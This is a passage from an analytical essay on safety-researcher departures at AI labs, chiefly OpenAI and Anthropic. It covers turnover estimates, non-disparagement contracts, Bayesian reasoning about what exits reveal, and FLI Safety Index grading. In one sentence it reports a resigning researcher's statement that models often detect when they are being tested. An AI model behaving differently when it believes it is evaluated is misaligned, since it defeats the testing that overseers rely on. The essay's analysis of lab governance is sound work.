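A list that OpenAI itself published avoids some of these problems, because nobody could have chosen the names afterwards to make the losses look bad. In May 2024 the company put five senior technical staff on its new Safety and Security Committee: Madry, Weng, Schulman, Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight. By April 2025 only Pachocki and Knight were still in the same or similar roles, according to Obsolete. But five people are far too few to give a reliable turnover rate.

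OpenAI probably lost AGI safety researchers unusually fast in 2024. That conclusion doesn't extend to its product safety or security staff, whom Kokotajlo did not count. It also doesn't show the turnover rate in 2026, for which the evidence is again mainly the names of individuals who left.

### OpenAI's other executives left too

Many of OpenAI's other leaders were also leaving, so high turnover among its safety leaders may mean less. In April 2026 the company lost its product chief, its enterprise technology chief and the head of Sora, its video generator, on a single day. Fidji Simo, Altman's second-in-command, stepped back that summer for health reasons. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left soon after, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

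Sachin Katti, who ran computing infrastructure, announced that his last day would be 15 November. India TV also lists Chris Malone and Peter Hoeschele among senior leaders who left or became advisers.

At least nine senior people outside safety left OpenAI between April and November, compared with five in safety or ethics (Agarwal, Achiam, Heidecke, Bakalar and Robinson). This does not show that safety leaders were more likely to stay, because OpenAI has many more leaders outside safety than in it. The five could be a much larger share of its safety leaders than the nine are of its other leaders.

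The general upheaval probably accounts for some of the safety departures. One of Axios' sources described the summer's changes as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Growth can also push out early employees. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, notes that Brundage had seen newer executives take over parts of his work, as often happens at fast-growing technology companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists Vallone alongside a research vice-president and an economist who left around the same time.

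However, general upheaval is a poor explanation for the vacancy in Preparedness. Safety leaders may have left at about the same rate as other executives, but OpenAI took far longer to replace one of the most important of them. After Candela moved, it went ten months without a head of Preparedness, whereas it promptly named replacements when Dresser and Katti left.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has lost safety staff too, though far fewer of its losses have made the news. Schulman joined from OpenAI in August 2024 and left for another start-up by February 2025, after about six months. According to Tang, Scandinaro was on an Anthropic safety team before he became OpenAI's head of Preparedness. He joined Anthropic in May 2025, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, so he stayed about nine months. His move was also a safety departure from Anthropic, though news coverage presented it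 as an appointment at OpenAI.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the outside evaluator METR. He explained his decision in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

Two other well-publicised departures do not count as safety turnover because neither person held a safety job, although both left partly over safety concerns. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) covers the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Shaya Zarkesh, who left around the same time as Benton, led a research infrastructure team.

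The list is almost certainly incomplete, because an ordinary researcher can leave without press coverage. Anthropic has around 5,300 employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. If 300 of them worked on safety (an invented figure) and 7% of those left each year, the rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's researchers and engineers, there would be 21 departures a year, many times the number the press has reported.

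EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has been there for only about nine months. Rapid hiring could produce that figure even if nobody left. If a company doubles its staff in nine months and keeps everyone, half its employees have been there for less than nine months. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year, according to the Zeki Data figures cited earlier, and at that rate a workforce doubles in almost exactly nine months.

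Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that few people leave Anthropic. He is criticising the company, so he has no obvious reason to flatter it. His account fits the hiring data, which suggest that Anthropic loses researchers and engineers at about a third of OpenAI's rate. Neither source separates safety staff from other employees, but Anthropic's safety staff would have to be leaving much faster than their colleagues to match the turnover Kokotajlo described at OpenAI.

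Low turnover in 2026 may also have had a financial cause. Stock made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in the latest quarter that TechRadar reports, and the company did not sell shares to the public until November. Employees who expected a large gain had good reason to wait before leaving. If departures rise once staff can sell, some of Anthropic's apparent stability will have been temporary.

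### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Turnover among safety staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is unknown, and a lack of headlines doesn't mean it is low. News about OpenAI and Anthropic occasionally mentions former employees of these three labs, but a few names don't show how many people stayed. For example, Joshua Saxe is a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, and Scandinaro was a product manager at Google DeepMind before he joined Anthropic.

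| Lab | Safety departures on public record | Evidence about staff in general | Safety turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Many, including most of its safety leaders of early 2024 | Loses about 21% of researchers and engineers a year | Probably high in 2024; unknown since |
| Anthropic | A few, including Schulman, Scandinaro and Benton | Loses about 7% a year | Probably lower than OpenAI's |
| Google DeepMind | Too few to judge | May lose about 27% a year | Unknown |
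| Meta | Too few to judge | Hired three researchers or engineers for each one lost in 2025 | Unknown |
| xAI | Too few to judge | No comparable figure | Unknown |

The estimate for Google DeepMind uses the same method as those for OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, so its losses would roughly equal its growth, which was about 27% a year. This is the least reliable of the three estimates, because the hiring ratio covers one quarter of 2026 while the growth rate is an average over several years. If growth had slowed to 10% a year by that quarter, the estimated loss would also be about 10%.

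If the higher figure is right and safety researchers leave as often as their colleagues, DeepMind could be losing them faster than OpenAI while attracting much less attention. OpenAI's losses are easier to notice because the company gave its safety teams distinctive names and their leaders public titles, such as head of preparedness.

Even at OpenAI, staff changes did not always become known promptly. The public learned of Madry's reassignment from a report in The Information, and of Candela's from his own LinkedIn post three weeks after he moved. A similar change at a company the size of Google or Meta could easily go unreported.

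Contracts can also hide why someone left. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep the shares they had earned, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Such an agreement can make a resignation over safety look like an ordinary change of job, though it can't hide the departure itself.

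## Do departures change how safe a lab looks, and should they?

Outsiders often learn that a safety researcher has left a lab but not why, and the reason matters more than the departure. A researcher who left for a higher salary may have thought the lab was careful enough, while one who gave up money to describe a specific failure may be one of the best sources outsiders will have on the lab's safety.

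Departures can affect a lab's reputation more or less than they should. An important resignation may go unnoticed, and a dramatic one can reach millions of people even if it reveals little.

### What leavers know and what they risk

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever until May 2024. On leaving, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team lacked computing power, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). As co-leader, he was in a position to know what the team had asked for and received. OpenAI could have answered the complaint about computing power with figures, so his statement was more useful to outsiders than a complaint about culture alone would have been.

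Daniel Kokotajlo had left the month before, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around AGI. Outsiders cannot check that prediction the way they could check a computing budget, but Kokotajlo was willing to lose money over it. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, in which departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their shares. By his own account, the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

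OpenAI removed the terms in May 2024 after the news site Vox exposed them, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo therefore kept his, but he could not have known he would when he refused, so his refusal was still a costly signal. Sam Altman apologised for the terms, but leaked paperwork later showed that he had approved the wording. Todor Markov, a safety researcher, left over the affair and accused Altman of lying to employees.

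Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He left without any Anthropic shares because employees must stay for six months before they own any, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He therefore had some financial reason to flatter OpenAI and none to flatter Anthropic, but he criticised both.

Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Coxon could see for himself that models often detect when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. But his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast, and giving up his shares does not make it more accurate.

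A departing employee's job also matters, because it affects what they know. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he knew a lot about how labs build models but was less likely to know how managers weighed a particular safety objection. Leike probably knew more about that, because he would have raised some of the objections himself.

### Why many departures reveal little

Researchers who can find work anywhere often leave for a better offer. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024, which gave him an interest in making OpenAI look careless. The move doesn't discredit his complaint, because a researcher who thought OpenAI was neglecting safety would also have looked for a lab he considered more careful.

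John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI after Leike left, made the same move that August. But he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to it. This was nearly the opposite of what Leike had said less than three months earlier. OpenAI may have improved after Leike's complaint, or Schulman, one of its co-founders, may have wanted to leave on good terms.

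Others leave because they think they can do more good elsewhere. Miles Brundage left OpenAI for independent policy work, and Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR. Someone can believe AI needs more outside scrutiny without believing their employer is worse than its competitors.

Reorganisations also cause people to leave. If a company dissolves a safety team and four of the team's members resign, outsiders should mostly judge the decision to dissolve the team. Treating the reorganisation and the four resignations as five separate warnings would count much of the same evidence several times.

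Dismissals are especially hard to interpret because the two sides usually disagree about the reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, says OpenAI fired him in 2024 for sending board members a memo about security gaps, but OpenAI says it fired him for leaking confidential information. Google says Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, resigned in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, while Gebru says Google fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition supporting her, but their support does not establish what happened.

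### Blaming one lab or the whole industry

A departing employee's complaint can change how people rank the labs only if it applies more to one lab than to the others. Leike's complaint concerned OpenAI. Coxon criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

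Coxon contrasted the two companies in his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed how dangerous the technology might be. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger well but were racing to get there first because they did not trust anyone else to act responsibly.

A job seeker choosing between the two labs could read this as a small point in Anthropic's favour, but a legislator deciding whether to trust either of them would see it as bad for both, and arguably worse for Anthropic, because its staff know what they are risking. Coxon wanted the labs to coordinate, and suggested that avoiding a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable, so no single lab could satisfy him by improving its own tests.

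In his farewell message in October 2024, Brundage similarly wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. People who cite his resignation as evidence that OpenAI is less safe than Anthropic or Google are making a comparison he did not make.

The reply to Coxon from inside Anthropic may be more informative than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger knows more about that subject than a pretraining researcher would. He said this while still working there, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates open disagreement, but his statement gives outsiders little comfort about its readiness.

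### What it means when nobody leaves

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is useful for thinking about silence. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and complain. Leike and Coxon chose exit and then criticised their employers in public, while Hubinger used voice.

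Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its most forceful critics. A lab could become quieter after a wave of resignations without fixing anything. He also observed that people sometimes stay in an organisation they think is doing great harm because they believe it would do worse without them. If Coxon described his Anthropic colleagues accurately, many of them have this reason to stay.

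A lab may have no safety departures because its staff are content, or because managers act on complaints before anyone wants to leave. But its staff may also be unhappy and staying until they receive their shares, or it may have very few safety staff to lose. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the scarcity of reported safety departures there is not reassuring.

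Contracts can also keep departing staff quiet, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used them. In mid-2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had been putting non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. He said it had started removing them, and that former staff who had signed such agreements were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

Meta has enforced its terms by obtaining an emergency ruling from an arbitrator against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director who published a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says the ruling does not prevent her from speaking to Congress. Separately, a US labour judge ruled in 2024 that agreements Meta had offered more than 7,000 laid-off employees were unlawfully broad.

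The Future of Life Institute scores companies on whether their policies clearly state that such agreements cannot block reports about safety. In 2026 it gave Anthropic and Google 9 out of 10, OpenAI 7, and Meta and xAI zero. A zero may mean only that the Institute found no information. Still, outsiders have less reason to be reassured by a former Meta employee's silence than by a former Anthropic employee's.

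Fear can keep people from speaking up even if they have signed nothing. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees, along with people from other labs, published an open letter, "Right to Warn", demanding protection for staff who disclose risks. All the current employees who signed it did so anonymously. Brundage wrote that some colleagues believed speaking up would have bad consequences for them, but that people almost always overestimated how bad these would be.

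California's SB 53 has since made it somewhat safer for employees to report concerns. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, and requires the largest labs to provide an anonymous channel for concerns. If it works, some people who would once have resigned in protest may report a problem and stay. Outsiders would then see fewer such resignations, but would not necessarily learn what the employees had reported.

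### How far one departure should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating an estimate when new evidence arrives. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the lab were careless than if it were careful. In this example, which uses invented percentages, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is careless, and then one of three things happens.

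| What the outsider learns | Chance of this in a year if the lab is careless | Chance if it is careful | New estimate that the lab is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior safety researcher leaves and gives no reason | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| A researcher gives up shares to warn about the whole industry | 6% | 4% | 39% |
| A researcher gives up shares to accuse the lab of a specific failure | 10% | 1% | 81% |

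For the unexplained exit, the calculation is:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.34

A senior departure alone hardly changes the estimate of how safe a lab is, because careful labs lose senior people almost as often as careless ones do. A specific accusation is much rarer at both kinds of lab, but it changes the estimate more because it is ten times as likely at a careless one. A general warning has little effect, even though the person making it gives something up, because people who fear the whole industry could resign from a careful lab too.

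The jump is large only if careful labs rarely face such accusations. If they faced one in 3% of years instead of 1%, perhaps because some leavers misunderstand what they saw, the estimate would rise only to 59%. A leaver can reduce this problem by naming dates, documents or decisions, so that the lab or a regulator can check the claim.

Five unexplained exits would raise the estimate from 30% to 52% if they were unrelated. But if all five people left because the company dissolved their team, or because the same rival offered them jobs, the estimate should be much closer to the 34% for a single exit. Accusations can also share a source. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in the same month as Leike and raised similar concerns. Her statement adds a lot if she based it on her own experience, and less if she relied on what the Superalignment team had told her.

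Contracts that bar former staff from criticising a lab change what outsiders should infer from their silence. Suppose someone has left a lab, and an outsider now sees a 30% chance that the lab is careless. Suppose also that 40% of leavers from a careless lab would criticise it if they were free to, compared with 5% from a careful lab. If all leavers are free to speak, this one's silence lowers the estimate to 21%. If contracts silence them all, the estimate stays at 30%. A lab that wants outsiders to treat quiet departures as harmless therefore has a reason to let its former staff criticise it.

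### Should safety staff sit inside research teams?

Some departures from OpenAI followed decisions to break up separate safety teams or merge them with research teams. Whether those decisions should worry outsiders depends on what kind of work the safety teams did.

Labs have good reason to put safety researchers in the teams that build the models. The researchers can spot a problem during training, when changing course is easier than repairing a finished model. They use the same tools and computing power as their colleagues, who find it harder to dismiss safety as another department's job. Leike's complaint partly supports this arrangement, because he said Superalignment could not get enough computing power even though it was a separate team with a famous leader and a public mission.

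Separating safety staff from other teams can also cause confusion. In the mid-2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute told Google DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team. Specialists who work apart from everyone else may understand a danger well but have little effect on the product.

A safety researcher who reports to the manager of a new model depends on someone with a strong interest in releasing it. After losing a few arguments, even an honest researcher may raise only the objections they expect to succeed. Senior leaders may then hear that the team has no major concerns when its members have stopped mentioning them.

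Embedding safety researchers in product groups also makes turnover harder to measure. If an embedded alignment researcher slowly spends less time on safety, there is no resignation or reassignment to count. The company can truthfully say that nobody left, even though it does less safety work than before.

A lab can avoid much of this conflict by separating research from approval. Researchers who make models safer can work beside the people who train them, while a smaller group that does not report to those people decides whether the models are safe enough. Banks similarly let traders manage their own risks but give another department the power to limit those risks.

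That group needs real authority. One of the Institute's reviewers wrote in 2025 that if nobody has power, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so merging safety with research is riskier there than at a lab whose reviewers can block a release. By the same reasoning, outsiders should worry more when a lab loses someone who could stop a release than when it loses one of many alignment researchers.

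### Do expert raters count departures against a lab?

Expert raters consider departures. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has an indicator for how a company treats employees who raise concerns, and "departures linked to safety governance" are one of six kinds of evidence listed for it. The others include the company's use of non-disparagement agreements, its record with whistleblowers, and leaks of safety information.

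Reviewers have also cited departures or their consequences in published comments. In the Future of Life Institute's first index, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), they praised OpenAI's original nonprofit structure but said that its disbanding of safety teams and shift towards profit raised concerns. In mid-2025 they received evidence naming Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage and several others who had left, and the Institute advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

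By 2026 departures had become less prominent. The evidence on OpenAI had one sentence on the earlier "safety-driven resignations". Under this indicator, it did not list the end of the Mission Alignment team that February or Aleksander Madry's resignation in May. In published comments on OpenAI's treatment of critics, reviewers cited the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination.

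The Institute also asks reviewers to give evidence from the past 24 months twice as much weight as older evidence. The evidence cutoff for the 2026 edition was 3 June, when the resignations of Leike and Kokotajlo were just over two years old. A reviewer who followed the guidance would have given them half the weight of newer evidence.

Departures can change a company's overall score only slightly unless reviewers choose to stress them. The indicator that includes them is one of four on governance, and governance is one of six domains. If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, raising this one from an F to an A+ would add 0.18 to the overall score. If departures made up a sixth of the indicator, they could change the score by about 0.03, compared with Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI.

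Reviewers may give departures more weight than this, since the Institute sets no fixed weights. A resignation may also affect how they judge a lab's safety framework or its plans for controlling future systems. The published grades show that turnover is part of the case against OpenAI, but they don't show whether either effect occurred or how many points, if any, the company has lost because of turnover.

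Reviewers also differed on how to treat labs with no known cases. Some said there was little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Neither group could tell whether staff at those companies were satisfied or afraid.

### Did OpenAI's standing fall after people left?

The Index has no grade for OpenAI from before the main departures. The Institute began collecting evidence for the first edition on 14 May 2024, the week Leike and Sutskever resigned. OpenAI received a D+ overall in that edition (a score of 1.32). It scored 2.10 in mid-2025 and 2.28 in mid-2026, and its governance grade rose from D+ to C- and then to C.

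OpenAI also overtook Google DeepMind during this period, although many more of its safety leaders were publicly known to have left. So the reviewers did not let departures outweigh everything else, though the departures may still have lowered OpenAI's score.

Changes in the Index explain some of the rise. OpenAI declined to take part in the first edition's survey, which lowered its grade in one domain by a step, but it answered in 2025. The Institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and then raised it to 37, and some of the reviewers were different.

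The dispute over exit agreements may have helped OpenAI's later grades. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the press exposed terms that restricted what departing staff could say. In mid-2025 it was the only company in the Index that had published such a policy, and the Institute listed this among the reasons OpenAI ranked second.

Public polls are even less useful for judging whether departures change how safe a lab looks. Morning Consult's comparison begins in April 2025, nearly a year after Leike left, and most people knew too little about the labs to have reacted to the departures.

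If departures hurt OpenAI anywhere, they probably did so among researchers, who know the people involved. Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic do not prove that this happened, because engineers also had financial and technical reasons to switch. Some people surely refused to apply to OpenAI, but outsiders cannot count them.

Timing makes all these comparisons difficult. Leike resigned in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and within days the company also faced a row over its exit agreements and a complaint from the actor Scarlett Johansson about a voice in ChatGPT. A poll taken that June could not have shown which of these had changed people's minds. A lab's reputation may also contribute to departures, since staff who read that their employer is careless have another reason to leave.

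None of the polls discussed earlier asked the same people about a lab before and after they heard of a resignation, so the evidence about reputation is indirect. It supports the claim that critics and expert raters cite turnover, but it doesn't establish whether turnover has changed many people's opinions.

### How news reports treated Coxon's resignation

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, so it was more likely than most resignations to affect public opinion. Mills called his departure "particularly striking" because people had traditionally seen Anthropic as more cautious than other labs. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* said that quitting Anthropic over safety sends a stronger signal than quitting another company.

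The press argument doesn't account for whom Anthropic hires. A company that attracts people who fear catastrophic risk will employ more people who might resign over it, even if the company behaves well. Such a resignation would be stronger evidence at a lab whose staff had mostly dismissed the danger. The argument also depends on reading Coxon's complaint as mainly about Anthropic, although he accused OpenAI as well.

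The account of his sacrifice changed slightly as it spread. Mills wrote that researchers who had previously resigned over safety had "presumably" waited until they owned their shares. NDTV restated this as fact and said that most of them had cashed out first, though Mills had not said that they sold their shares. Both outlets called Coxon a whistleblower, a word that usually describes someone who exposes wrongdoing, even though he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

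NDTV said it was too early to know whether the resignation would change anything. View counts do not measure persuasion, since the same person can view a post several times and many viewers may have already agreed with it. Anthropic disclosed its fourth hacking incident on 9 September, the day Coxon's interview appeared, so anyone who thought worse of the company that week could have been reacting to either story or both.

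### What company directors' resignations can teach

Researchers have studied departures more thoroughly in publicly traded companies. In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz examined directors who left company boards unexpectedly. Independent directors, who are supposed to oversee managers without working for them, somewhat resemble safety staff because they see information that outsiders do not and their reputations can suffer if something goes wrong.

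After a surprise departure, companies tended to perform worse and were more likely to correct their published accounts or be sued by shareholders. Share prices fell when the departures became public, which suggests that investors treated them as bad news, and on average they were right to.

The researchers then asked whether losing the director had caused the trouble or whether the director had left because they expected it. They compared these departures with directors' deaths, which also remove a member from the board but usually have nothing to do with the company's prospects. The evidence fitted better with directors leaving because they expected trouble. If the same is true of safety staff, a lab cannot fix the underlying problem just by hiring a replacement.

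The finding supports the idea that an unexpected exit can reveal something even when the person leaving says nothing, but it does not show how much a safety researcher's exit reveals. Directors have a strong reason to leave early because they may be sued over a company's failures, a risk that is much lower for ordinary researchers. Listed companies must also announce directors' departures promptly, whereas a lab can lose a safety researcher without telling anyone.

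Investors can eventually check their judgement about a director's exit against later accounts and lawsuits. Judgements about catastrophic AI risk can't be checked in the same way, because a careless lab may go years without a disaster. The share price response when safety staff leave a listed AI company would be a weak guide to that risk, since share prices mainly reflect expected profits and investors might welcome a departure that sped up the next release.
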